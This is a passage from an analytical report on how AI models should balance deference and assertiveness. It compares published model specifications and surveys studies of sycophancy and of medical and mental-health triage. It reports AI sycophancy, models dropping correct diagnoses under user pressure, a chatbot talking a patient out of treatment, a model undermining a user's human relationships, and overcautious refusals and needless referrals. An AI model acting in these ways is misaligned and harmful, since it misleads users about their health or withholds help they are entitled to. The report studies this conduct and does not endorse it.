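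Sharma and colleagues describe a group of real conversations, some lasting more than 200 exchanges, in which Claude told users what to do about spending, dating, careers and other personal matters. Users often asked for its approval and adopted its moral language. An assistant can also weaken other people's influence on a user. In a test with a simulated user, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found that Gemini 3.7 Flash called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". Mill was unsure how much freedom to allow advisers who profit from their advice, and a company that earns money from frequent use has a similar conflict of interest.

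If an assistant spent an hour persuading someone to value independence over friendship, that person's later preference for independence is weak evidence of what they wanted all along. But more guidance could easily make the problem worse. The assistant could instead remind the user of the priorities they stated at the start, say which arguments it introduced, and suggest talking to someone who knows them. If the user still prefers independence, the assistant should accept that. People often change their minds through conversation, and the new view can still be their own.

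### Whether silence respects autonomy

Raising a concern can be compatible with respecting a user's autonomy, despite the further objection that respecting autonomy means simply doing what the user asks. *Position* reports that many assistants already work roughly as this objection would require, complying unless a safety rule applies and avoiding unsolicited advice. But the investor who believes they can withdraw the money at any time is not knowingly choosing a five-year lock-in. Feinberg, as Begon quotes him, thought that choices made in ignorance can be as "alien" to us as someone else's. Medical consent follows a similar principle, and Emanuel and Emanuel cite a 1972 American court ruling that defines true consent as "the informed exercise of a choice", which requires some knowledge of the options and their risks.

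An uninformed choice can still be the user's own, because nobody knows everything about a decision. Dworkin doubts that a choice of medicine is always less autonomous when it is based on inaccurate information. The assistant should therefore concentrate on facts that change what the user is agreeing to, such as the lock-in, and leave out most general statistics about restaurants.

People can also reasonably choose not to know something. The Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* lists both a right to know and a right not to know among the values that govern medical care. A user who asks an assistant to explain their test results without survival estimates has made an informed decision about what to leave out, unlike the investor who doesn't know about the lock-in.

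Even silence can be paternalistic. Dworkin counts withholding information that someone has a right to have as a clear case of interference. If an assistant notices the five-year term but says nothing because the user sounds excited and it wants to spare them disappointment, it withholds a fact they need, without their consent and for their supposed good.

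## What developers' published specifications ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave, including when to object to a plan and when to simply do the task. The companies use these documents in training and testing, so new wording can eventually affect how often an assistant lectures or stays silent. Both documents roughly favor stating a concern once and then helping. OpenAI relies mostly on ranked rules, while Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and trusts the model's judgment.

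OpenAI revises the Model Spec every few months. It added principles for teenagers in December 2025, made smaller changes in August 2026 and reorganized the whole document on October 29, 2026. Anthropic published Claude's constitution in January 2026. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

### Five rules and who can change them

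Every rule in the Model Spec has one of five levels of authority. Root rules apply in every conversation. System rules can vary between products or groups of users, but only OpenAI can change them. Operators can override developer-level defaults with explicit instructions, and both operators and users can override user-level defaults in the same way. Guidelines are weaker still, because context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

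The table shows the five rules that bear most directly on deference and assertion, with their levels in the October 2025 version.

| Rule | What OpenAI asks of the model | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Don't be sycophantic | Keep the facts the same however the user phrases the question, and give honest criticism of their work | User |
| Assume an objective point of view | Describe the significant views fairly, without pretending that weak ones have strong evidence | User |
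| Avoid overstepping | Do what the user asked, and leave the rest of their text or code alone | User |
| Highlight possible misalignments | Briefly mention a conflict with the user's long-term goals, then respect their decision | Guideline |
| State assumptions and ask clarifying questions | Ask when a wrong guess would do more harm than the interruption | Guideline |

The two rules that tell the model to speak up or ask are the easiest to override. If the restaurant investor is clearly in a hurry, that context may be enough for the assistant to leave out its general misgivings. But it is not allowed to praise the plan just because the investor sounds excited, since only an explicit request can override the rule against sycophancy. OpenAI makes truthfulness and objectivity harder to override because it does not want them to change with the mood of a conversation. It puts as many other instructions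 as it can at the guideline level, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

An operator can override a user-level default, and its instructions outrank the user's. A company could tell its assistant never to comment on customers' plans, and the customers might not know. OpenAI relies on the market to deal with operators who restrict users too much, because users can go elsewhere. Users rarely notice a missing warning, though, so this argument is weaker for missing warnings than for refusals. ChatGPT users have more protection, since OpenAI commits not to let customization in ChatGPT override anything above the guideline level. A warmer default personality should not override the rule against sycophancy, but it could in principle make the model slower to mention a conflict with the user's goals.

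### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI now organizes its Model Spec around five values: serving what people actually intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open about what the model does, helping people make their own choices, and taking care in its work. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models take increasingly consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

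OpenAI's updated Model Spec describes both over-deference and over-assertion, though under other names. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that follows instructions only literally or aims for immediate approval, and against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants, which risks "paternalism or worse". OpenAI wants its model, which it now calls GPT, to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more slowly. For instance, GPT can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

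This is very close to judging a response by what the user would endorse, and it has the same weakness, which is that the model has to guess. OpenAI limits the damage from a bad guess by having the model mostly just raise the point. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should also check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection. How sure it should be before checking is a matter of judgment, since it would question nearly every request if it checked whenever regret was conceivable and would hardly ever ask if it waited until it was almost certain.

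OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and its models should now adapt their style to what people prefer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity remains a stronger default. Users can ask GPT to take a particular perspective, but it should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. This separates style from substance in easy cases. GPT can use a friendly tone with a novelist who prefers one, but it should not tell them that a dull chapter is gripping. Encouragement is harder to classify, because a user who likes enthusiasm may take "This is a great start" as a judgment of the work.

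OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling side effects from root to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Under this rule, the model should, among other things, prefer reversible actions. Mowshowitz dislikes the change but reports an assessment by Anthropic's Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. He finds the new version of the specification similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the earlier levels are probably still a fair guide to most of the rules, although OpenAI did adjust some defaults.

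### What Anthropic means by helpfulness

Anthropic does not rank its advice on helpfulness by level in this way. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues list five things Claude should attend to when it helps someone.

Claude should read a person's immediate desires neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want a different argument. Claude should also consider the person's final goals, the purposes behind the request. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them. Background desiderata are unstated standards, such as staying in the programming language the user already uses.

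The remaining two are autonomy and well-being, and they can conflict. Autonomy covers an operator's right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them, and a user's right to decide matters within their own purview. Anthropic's example is a user who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix the bug the user's way. Well-being means giving weight to the user's long-term flourishing as well as what they want now. If someone mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

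The user can usually test the bug fix and undo it, but Askell and colleagues apply a similar principle to more serious choices. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, they say Claude has to weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy and should generally lean towards autonomy.

Anthropic also tells Claude that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", because a refusal has downsides even though it can't directly contribute to a harmful act. A tenant who gets no help with a court form, for example, may lose the hearing. Askell and colleagues describe the risks of over-caution as just as real as the risks of harm or dishonesty, and their examples include needless caveats, unrequested moralizing and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. This does not mean the risks are equally large. Anthropic accepts that failing to help is sometimes justified despite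 the downsides, so it requires Claude to weigh them but doesn't decide in advance whether they outweigh the reasons to refuse.

Anthropic's constitution also asks Claude to avoid over-deference. Claude should not flatter people or try to make them reliant on it, and it should give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome.

### The restaurant letter under both documents

Suppose the investor wants to put $20,000 of emergency savings into the restaurant and has overlooked the five-year lock-in. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents support mentioning the lock-in and writing the letter. OpenAI's supports mentioning it because it would materially change the investor's understanding, and Anthropic's because it bears on the investor's final goals and Claude has a general duty to share relevant information. If the investor understands the lock-in and still wants to go ahead, both companies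 want the model to respect that decision.

Both documents forbid the assistant from quietly turning the acceptance letter into a request for more time. Askell and colleagues say that Claude should not do something other than what the user requested unless the user asks, and should not pass off a deliberately weakened result as its best work. OpenAI's rule against overstepping has much the same effect.

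The documents differ more over when the model should raise a concern. In OpenAI's October 2025 example of the impulsive resignation letter, the model raised the user's earlier priorities in the approved answer before drafting anything. Anthropic's bug example suggests voicing the concern and doing the work. If the investor had once called financial security a top priority, OpenAI's example would support mentioning this before drafting the letter, while Anthropic's would support drafting it and adding a note. The difference is small if the investor replies at once, but it matters more to someone who expects to find a finished letter an hour later.

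Under Anthropic's text, however, concern for the investor's well-being could justify a pause. OpenAI's October 2026 passage requires only that GPT raise the consideration "when appropriate", not that it pause. Two careful people could apply either document to this letter and disagree about whether to ask first.

They could also disagree about the savings. The investor has missed the lock-in but surely knows that they are spending their emergency money. One sentence about the savings might be useful, or it might be the kind of needless caveat that Anthropic warns against. Both companies leave the model to judge from the conversation whether the investor has already thought about it.

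### A dispute about a fact

OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications leave the assistant less room for judgment on questions of fact. Suppose an assistant helping a user write a travel leaflet mentions that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney. I lived there for years." Under both specifications, the assistant should stand by Canberra. OpenAI lets the model acknowledge why someone might think otherwise, but not change its position solely to agree. Anthropic wants Claude to be diplomatic without being dishonest, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

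Suppose the user then says, "Fine, but put Sydney in the leaflet." OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that explicit instructions can change, and argues that an explicit request keeps any shift in factual stance visible. Anthropic's standard is stricter. Askell and colleagues say that Claude should basically never lie to the people it talks to, though this covers only what Claude sincerely asserts in its own voice. Claude can still write false statements in a performance, such as a persuasive essay or a part in a play.

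OpenAI's exception and Anthropic's overlap in practice, since an explicit request for a false statement usually makes the pretense obvious. Claude could point out the mistake and then write the sentence about Sydney, because the words would be the user's, but it could not tell the user, "You're right, it's Sydney," just to end the argument. Both companies also limit help that harms other people. A wrong capital in the leaflet would mostly embarrass its author, but a wrong emergency number could endanger a reader.

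Neither document provides a formula for how much weight to give the user's word. A user's remark that "I lived there" is little evidence of which city is the capital. But a model that hasn't seen recent news can't rule out a user's claim that parliament voted last week to move the capital, so it should say what it knows and how recent its information is, and look up the answer if it can.

Political questions often have no such answer. By default, both companies want their models to describe the main positions fairly rather than adopt the user's. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, also encourages thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions and treats no idea as inherently off limits for discussion.

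### Firmer rules for distress and for teenagers

OpenAI asks for more assertiveness in some areas. In October 2025 it extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, where the model should acknowledge the person's feelings without reinforcing baseless beliefs. It also added a root-level section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Users can't turn that section off, even if they say the assistant is the only companion they want.

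The under-18 principles of December 2025, which apply to users aged 13 to 17, go further. OpenAI describes them as additional safeguards among its hard rules. The model should refuse to help hide harm or to take part in dangerous activities, substance misuse, or sexualized or violent immersive roleplay. When there is a credible risk, it should prioritize prevention and early intervention, suggest safer alternatives, and encourage the teenager to involve a parent, another trusted adult, or a professional. The August 2026 revision clarified how the model should conduct relationships with teenagers.

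Much of this would count as over-assertion if the user were an adult. A 30-year-old who asks for help planning a severe diet without telling their family has a strong claim to decide who knows, even if the assistant should mention the medical dangers. If the user is 15, OpenAI wants the model to refuse to help conceal the harm and to suggest involving an adult. The argument for treating them differently is that teenagers are still learning to judge risks and that other people are partly responsible for their safety. OpenAI still wants the model to be respectful and transparent, so the principles do not allow it to talk down to teenagers.

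The policy can fail the teenagers it is meant to protect. A teenager who expects the assistant to bring up their parents may stop mentioning the problem, and a parent may be the cause of it. OpenAI partly allows for this by including other trusted adults and professionals. Research on teenagers is needed to find out whether the principles lead more of them to get help or just drive some of them to another chatbot.

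The system can also mistake adults for teenagers and restrict them unnecessarily. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the system classifies 90% of each group correctly. It will identify 90 of the teenagers, but will also treat 90 adults as minors. Half of the people under the stricter rules will be adults, and 10 teenagers will still get the adult rules. A more sensitive test would catch more teenagers but also misclassify more adults.

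Anthropic requires users of its own chat service to be adults, but expects that Claude will sometimes talk to minors through other companies' products. It tells Claude to adjust to signs that a user is a minor and to lean towards age-appropriate answers, but not to guess someone's age from inconclusive evidence. This leaves more to the model's judgment than OpenAI's separate set of principles does. Anthropic's approach probably spares some adults needless restrictions, but it risks missing a teenager who writes like an adult.

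### How OpenAI measures compliance

OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Model Spec with a set of 596 short conversations. These cover 225 "focus areas", each an important clause in the document (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Every conversation comes with a short note on what compliance would mean. In one, an operator has instructed the model to always reply with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so the compliant answer is one haiku.

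GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if its median score is 6 or 7. The overall pass rates were 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84% and 87%.

Scores have improved greatly since GPT-4o. Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the improvement to real progress, but some of it reflects changes to the document since OpenAI trained the older models. If the prompts were a random sample of possible ones, each score would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the gap at the top between 89% and 87% could easily be chance. The highest-scoring model also graded its own answers. OpenAI checked the grading notes against human judgments of sample replies, which makes serious favoritism less likely but doesn't rule it out.

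A model that scores 89% fails about 66 prompts, and the score doesn't show whether it was too agreeable on them, too assertive, or wrong for an unrelated reason. Two models could both score 89% and need opposite corrections, like the invented agreeable and stubborn assistants that gave the same number of right answers. A new version of a model could also replace one kind of error with the other and get the same score.

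Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute totals too seriously, because the totals don't weight prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. They recommend comparing models section by section. For example, GPT-5 Thinking beat GPT-4o by almost 30 percentage points in the section on doing the best work. But a section can include rules against both over-deference and over-assertion, and the test has fewer than three prompts per focus area on average, so one changed answer could move the result for a single clause by a third or more. The pass rate also doesn't show how serious the failures are, because a slightly preachy reply that earns a 5 fails just as a dangerous one does.

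The prompts are text-only and mostly simple, and they predate the October 2026 rewrite. To measure the balance between over-deference and over-assertion, OpenAI could publish separate failure rates for prompts where the model should object and prompts where it should not, ideally using closely matched pairs of prompts. Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer conversations and more prompts per topic, which would make these rates more reliable.

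### Criticisms and replies

One criticism is that the documents serve the companies that write them. One of OpenAI's three overall goals is to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. A company with that goal may prefer a needless refusal to a harmful answer that ends up in the news. A company that wants its assistant to be popular may instead be tempted to make it too deferential, because agreeable assistants get better ratings.

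OpenAI replies that these are the company's goals, not goals it wants the model to pursue. It also commits to optimizing answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and it had set an internal target for daily use only months before it restated the commitment. Anthropic writes that Claude is central to its commercial success, but that it doesn't want Claude to value that success for its own sake. A commercial motive doesn't make an instruction wrong, since the investor benefits from getting the letter whatever Anthropic gains. But it is a reason to check the companies' behavior against both their own specifications and outcomes for users.

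A more practical problem is that the specifications use vague words such as "appropriate", "briefly" and "on reflection", which settle few disputes. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Model Spec's new examples, several considerations all support the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict.

OpenAI's tobacco example shows what he means, although it predates the revision. A user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply provides the plan, while the disapproved one demands that the user first address the ethics of the business. The example clearly rules out making help conditional on a moral justification. It leaves open the harder question of whether the plan may include a sentence about the health effects of smoking.

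OpenAI argues that examples and lists of considerations help where no mechanical rule exists, and says it prefers examples near an important boundary. It compares the Model Spec to a constitution together with case law, since general principles can't anticipate every case. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects a complete set of rules, but it doesn't fully answer Mowshowitz, who wants harder examples and not necessarily more rules. Two letters that differ only in whether the user has read the five-year term would clarify the boundary much more than another obvious case.

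The companies also disagree about how much to rely on rules. Askell and colleagues worry that if Claude is taught to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and then behave that way elsewhere. If they are right, a rule meant to prevent one harm could make the model over-assertive in general. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't decide between values. If the only rule were to be "helpful and safe", the public would have no text to debate, and the model would make all the decisions.

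Both arguments have some force. Rules make an error easier to identify, because a critic can point to the sentence the model broke. Reasons may carry over better to a case nobody foresaw. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between the two companies has widened because OpenAI has removed its section on loving humanity, which it classed as style, and he considers the removal a mistake. Neither company has published a comparison of which approach produces fewer errors of either kind.

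Another complaint is that the documents describe models that don't exist yet. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec for behavior up to three months ahead, and it acknowledges that its models don't fully reflect the current version. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI also made GPT-6 less flattering for free ChatGPT users on the day it published the revision. Such a gap is reasonable in a statement of aims, but it lets a company describe any failure as a delay unless outsiders can see how long the failure lasts.

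The companies also mostly judge their own documents. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note that little independent guidance exists for writing them, and offer some in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new balance. Public comments may have the same bias as user complaints, however, because few people can tell when an assistant has left out a warning.

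## How much assertiveness suits health, relationships, money and creative work

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave their models to judge when a concern is worth raising. The right answer varies by subject because subjects differ in what an assistant can check and how easily a mistake can be undone. An assistant can look up the maximum dose of a painkiller but not what a user's husband said at dinner. A writer can reverse a bad edit in seconds, but someone who sleeps through a medical emergency may not recover.

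### Agreement across nine kinds of advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) compares the widest range of subjects. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 38,000 of those, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

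An automatic classifier then looked for sycophancy by checking whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, kept its praise proportionate and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. About a third of the sycophantic conversations were about relationships, so Anthropic concentrated on that topic.

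Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% where they didn't. Users pushed back more often about relationships (21%, against an average of 15% in other domains), but this explains very little of the higher rate of sycophancy there. If pushback raised the rate from 9% to 18% in every domain, the extra six percentage points of pushback would add only about half a point. Hearing only one side of a story probably matters more. Anthropic doesn't explain the sycophancy rate for spirituality, and some of the replies counted as sycophantic may not have been errors. A user who asks how their faith would have them grieve may want an answer from within that faith.

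To reduce sycophancy in conversations about relationships, Anthropic generated practice conversations in which users push back, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the replies against its constitution. It then tested new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and also improved in other domains. Anthropic can't say how much the practice conversations contributed, because many other things changed between the two models.

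The study did not measure over-assertion. The classifier would not have flagged a needless lecture, so the lower rate could partly reflect Claude becoming contrary in some conversations. Judging how assertive an assistant should be in each domain therefore requires other evidence, and almost no domain except health has much of it.

### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

Current models have extensive medical knowledge, but they depend on users to describe their symptoms. The University of Oxford reports a randomized trial in which nearly 1,300 people worked through medical scenarios. Those who used a language model made no better decisions than those who relied on web searches or their own judgment. The people using a model often didn't know which details to give it, and they struggled to tell the good advice in its replies from the bad. An assistant therefore often has good reason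 to ask a question about a user's health before it reassures or alarms them.

Adults have the right to refuse treatment, but they can't always undo the consequences. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times story about an elderly man with leukemia. A chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. Two researchers whose study the chatbot had cited said the chatbot was wrong, but he still refused the treatment. By the time he relented, it was too late.

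Most research on health advice concerns triage, or judging how urgently someone needs care. An assistant that tells a patient with an emergency to wait leaves out a warning the patient would have wanted, while one that sends a healthy person to a doctor gives an unnecessary warning.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The tool's advice was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), and too urgent in 83 of 128 responses to conditions that patients could watch at home (64.8%). Most of the needless referrals were for an ordinary appointment and none were to an emergency department, so the missed emergencies were by far the worse error.

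However, the figure for emergencies comes from only four cases, each involving either an asthma attack or ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health missed none of the textbook emergencies, such as stroke, in a further 128 responses. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested six other models on the same four cases in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). The models missed 17% of the emergencies in the original exam-style format, 50% when they answered patient-style messages in prose, and 21% when they answered the same messages with a single letter. Even the prose answers that counted as misses told patients to get medical care that day.

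Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the prose answers made their advice conditional, for example by telling patients to go to the emergency department if their blood sugar was above a certain level. Conditional advice is often the best reply when the assistant lacks one decisive fact, but it works only if the patient can check that fact or knows what to do if they can't.

Three other studies report both errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used psychiatric cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers respiratory questions, and *Large language models for late-life depression* covers depression in older people.

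| Test | Advice not urgent enough | Advice too urgent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, general medicine | 51.6% of emergencies | 64.8% of non-urgent cases |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases | 5.5% of emergencies | 53.8% of routine cases |
| Three chatbots, respiratory questions | 4.7% to 13.3% of all answers | 5.3% to 7.3% of all answers |
| Three chatbots, late-life depression | 10.0% to 22.2% of all answers | 7.8% to 11.1% of all answers |

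The top two rows give percentages of particular kinds of case and the bottom two give percentages of all answers, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But they show that chatbots can be too relaxed about health as well as too cautious. In the depression study, all three chatbots gave overly relaxed advice more often than overly urgent advice. ChatGPT-5.5, the most accurate of the three on respiratory questions, made the two errors about equally often.

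A needless appointment usually wastes a few hours and perhaps a fee, while a missed emergency can be fatal. An assistant following the expected-cost rule should therefore urge emergency care even when an emergency is fairly unlikely. The case for urging a visit is weaker for a sore throat, and weaker still if the visit would be expensive for the person.

### Going along with mistaken medical requests

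Triage tests mostly measure medical judgment, because the patients in them rarely argue. Ramaswamy and colleagues added one mild form of pressure, a remark that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. In borderline cases, the share of responses that shifted in urgency rose from 3.3% to 13.3% with this remark, but nearly all of the shifted advice stayed within the range doctors considered acceptable.

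Direct argument has a much larger effect. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models, many of them small, on 600 conversations in which a user defends an unsafe medical belief over five messages. The models agreed with the belief in 5.9% of replies to the first message. That rose to 58.5% once the user cited personal experience, and to 75.7% when the user finally demanded agreement. Any support for the belief counted as agreement, even with warnings attached. Models did worst when users were resisting advice to seek care. GPT-5.4-Mini did best, agreeing in 21.9% of its replies.

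Manoranjan and colleagues varied how wrong the patient was. Nine models diagnosed 1,391 cases, and a simulated patient then insisted on a different condition without mentioning any new symptoms. The models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations overall, and in 32.1% when it closely resembled the right one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rates for these close alternatives, at 10.7% and 15.7%. When the patient insisted on an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it, while Gemma-3-27B did half the time.

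The leading diagnosis also changed in 65% of conversations where patients expressed doubt without naming a condition. A test that counts only agreement with the patient would miss these changes. A model that drops a sound diagnosis because the patient dislikes it is treating displeasure as evidence, even if it switches to a condition the patient never suggested.

Backing down also doesn't reliably correct mistakes. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenged ten models four times in a row. On research questions with clear answers, GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its right answers but only 68.4% of its wrong ones. The models that resisted best, all from Google's Gemini family, tended to reply "Yes, but...", acknowledging the user's concern and keeping their position. Claude models, which gave way more easily on diagnoses, tended to reply "Yes, and...". The ten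 models are older than Claude Sonnet 5, so the ranking has probably changed, but "Yes, but..." is still a good way to reply to a worried patient.

Training can also make models too compliant. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models for false information that treated a drug's brand-name and generic versions as different drugs, much like asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models complied all 50 times, although they could match the two names correctly.

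The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on 300 examples of refusing such requests. Afterward, the models rejected 100% and 99% of similar requests about cancer drugs, but they complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 valid requests. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not cause over-rejection, because the models still complied with most valid requests and explained their refusals. But refusing a quarter or more of valid requests is a serious drawback, even if 20 requests are too few to measure the rate precisely.

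### False beliefs and false alarms in mental health

In conversations about mental health, the assistant often has only the user's words to go on, and an illness may have shaped them. Judging from the logs of delusional conversations, agreeing with a delusion can deepen it. But most people who mention sadness or worry are not in crisis, and they still have the right to decide whom they talk to.

An assistant can reinforce a false belief without openly agreeing with it. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle. A reply that lists unlikely ways it could happen and then offers reassurance makes the fear seem reasonable, when treatment aims to disprove it. The assistant should say plainly that HIV does not spread that way. If the user keeps asking, pointing out the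 repetition would be better than giving the same reassurance again.

The opposite error is treating ordinary distress, such as a student crying twice after a breakup, as an illness. *MHSafeEval* (2026) calls this "overpathologizing". Its milder forms include speculating that an everyday difficulty is a sign of a personality disorder. In the most severe form the paper describes, the assistant recommends a full psychiatric evaluation on thin evidence.

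The 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested overstated urgency in 763 of their 786 errors. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to exaggerate urgency more, but part of this trade-off seems avoidable. The chatbots ranked cases by urgency in a similar order and differed mainly in their cutoffs between urgency levels. When the researchers adjusted each chatbot's cutoffs, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies.

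Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, appeared for only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared every time when he described only his symptoms, and never when he added normal blood test results. Changing the threshold for showing the banner would not fix this, because something other than risk was triggering it.

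An assistant can also recognize a crisis and still respond incompletely. *DistressBench* (2026) scored 25 models on conversations written by clinicians and crisis counselors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it left out a needed step, such as naming the right crisis service.

Whether an assistant should keep recommending help after a user refuses it is a harder question. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Every chatbot recommended outside help when the user disclosed suicidal thoughts. The user then refused up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five pairs of older and newer versions,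 the newer one stopped sooner.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of the quality of a response. The Claude models stopped making referrals but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked about safety once the user had changed the subject. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% included a question about what was stopping the user from getting it. Asking that seems more useful than repeating a helpline number, because the answer might be something the assistant can help with, such as the cost or a bad experience with a previous call. Nobody has yet tested which approach leads more people to get help, and Nepal and colleagues don't settle how persistent an assistant should be.

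Users' wishes complicate the matter further. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Respondents ranked honesty above warmth, and the more serious their condition, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis. Most were already in clinical care, so they would have learned nothing new from advice to see a professional. Their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people, and an assistant could respond by helping them write to a friend.

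*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that a stock referral can make a teenager confiding in someone for the first time feel dismissed and less likely to seek help again. This is a plausible reason to improve the referral, but not to omit it. When someone is at high risk, what they want in the moment should affect how the assistant brings up outside help more than whether it does.

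### Relationships and one-sided accounts

When a user describes a quarrel, the assistant gets only one side of it. Anthropic found that Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. Claude also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness at their request.

A one-sided account is weak evidence because people tend to describe a quarrel in their own favor whoever caused it. Suppose users' partners are at fault in half of quarrels, and 90% of users blame the partner when the partner is at fault, while 70% do so when they are at fault themselves. Hearing a user blame their partner then raises the chance that the partner is at fault from 50% to only about 56%, which is far too little to justify calling the partner toxic.

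One partner's account is also too little evidence for telling the user that they are the problem. An assistant that corrects for sycophancy by siding with the absent partner would replace one unsupported verdict with another. Facts that users report against themselves are somewhat better evidence, since few people invent them. Someone who admits reading their partner's messages for a month probably did so. But an anxious or mistreated person may blame themselves for things that were not their fault, so the assistant should be more ready to believe what users say they did than their judgment that they were to blame.

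The decision to stay, leave or apologize belongs to the user. They can easily discard an unsent draft, but may find it hard to take back a message ending a marriage. The experiments on interpersonal conflict suggest that an assistant's approval of people's behavior makes them less willing to repair a relationship than its disapproval does. There is much less evidence on over-assertion, though some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them.

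The assistant can still be frank about what the user has shared. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Opus 4.7 based both statements on what the user had written, without guessing about the person receiving the texts.

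If a user reports violence or threats, the assistant should help without waiting to hear the other person's account. It can explain how to reach a domestic violence service and save evidence without judging who started the argument. This would do little harm if the user's account is incomplete, but delay could be very dangerous if it is accurate.

### Factual risks and risk preferences in money and law

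An assistant can often look up a tax limit, a fee or a filing deadline. It usually can't see the user's other accounts, and it can't determine how much risk they should want to take. The assistant should correct a mistake about the rules even if the user didn't ask, but it shouldn't treat the user's taste for risk as a mistake.

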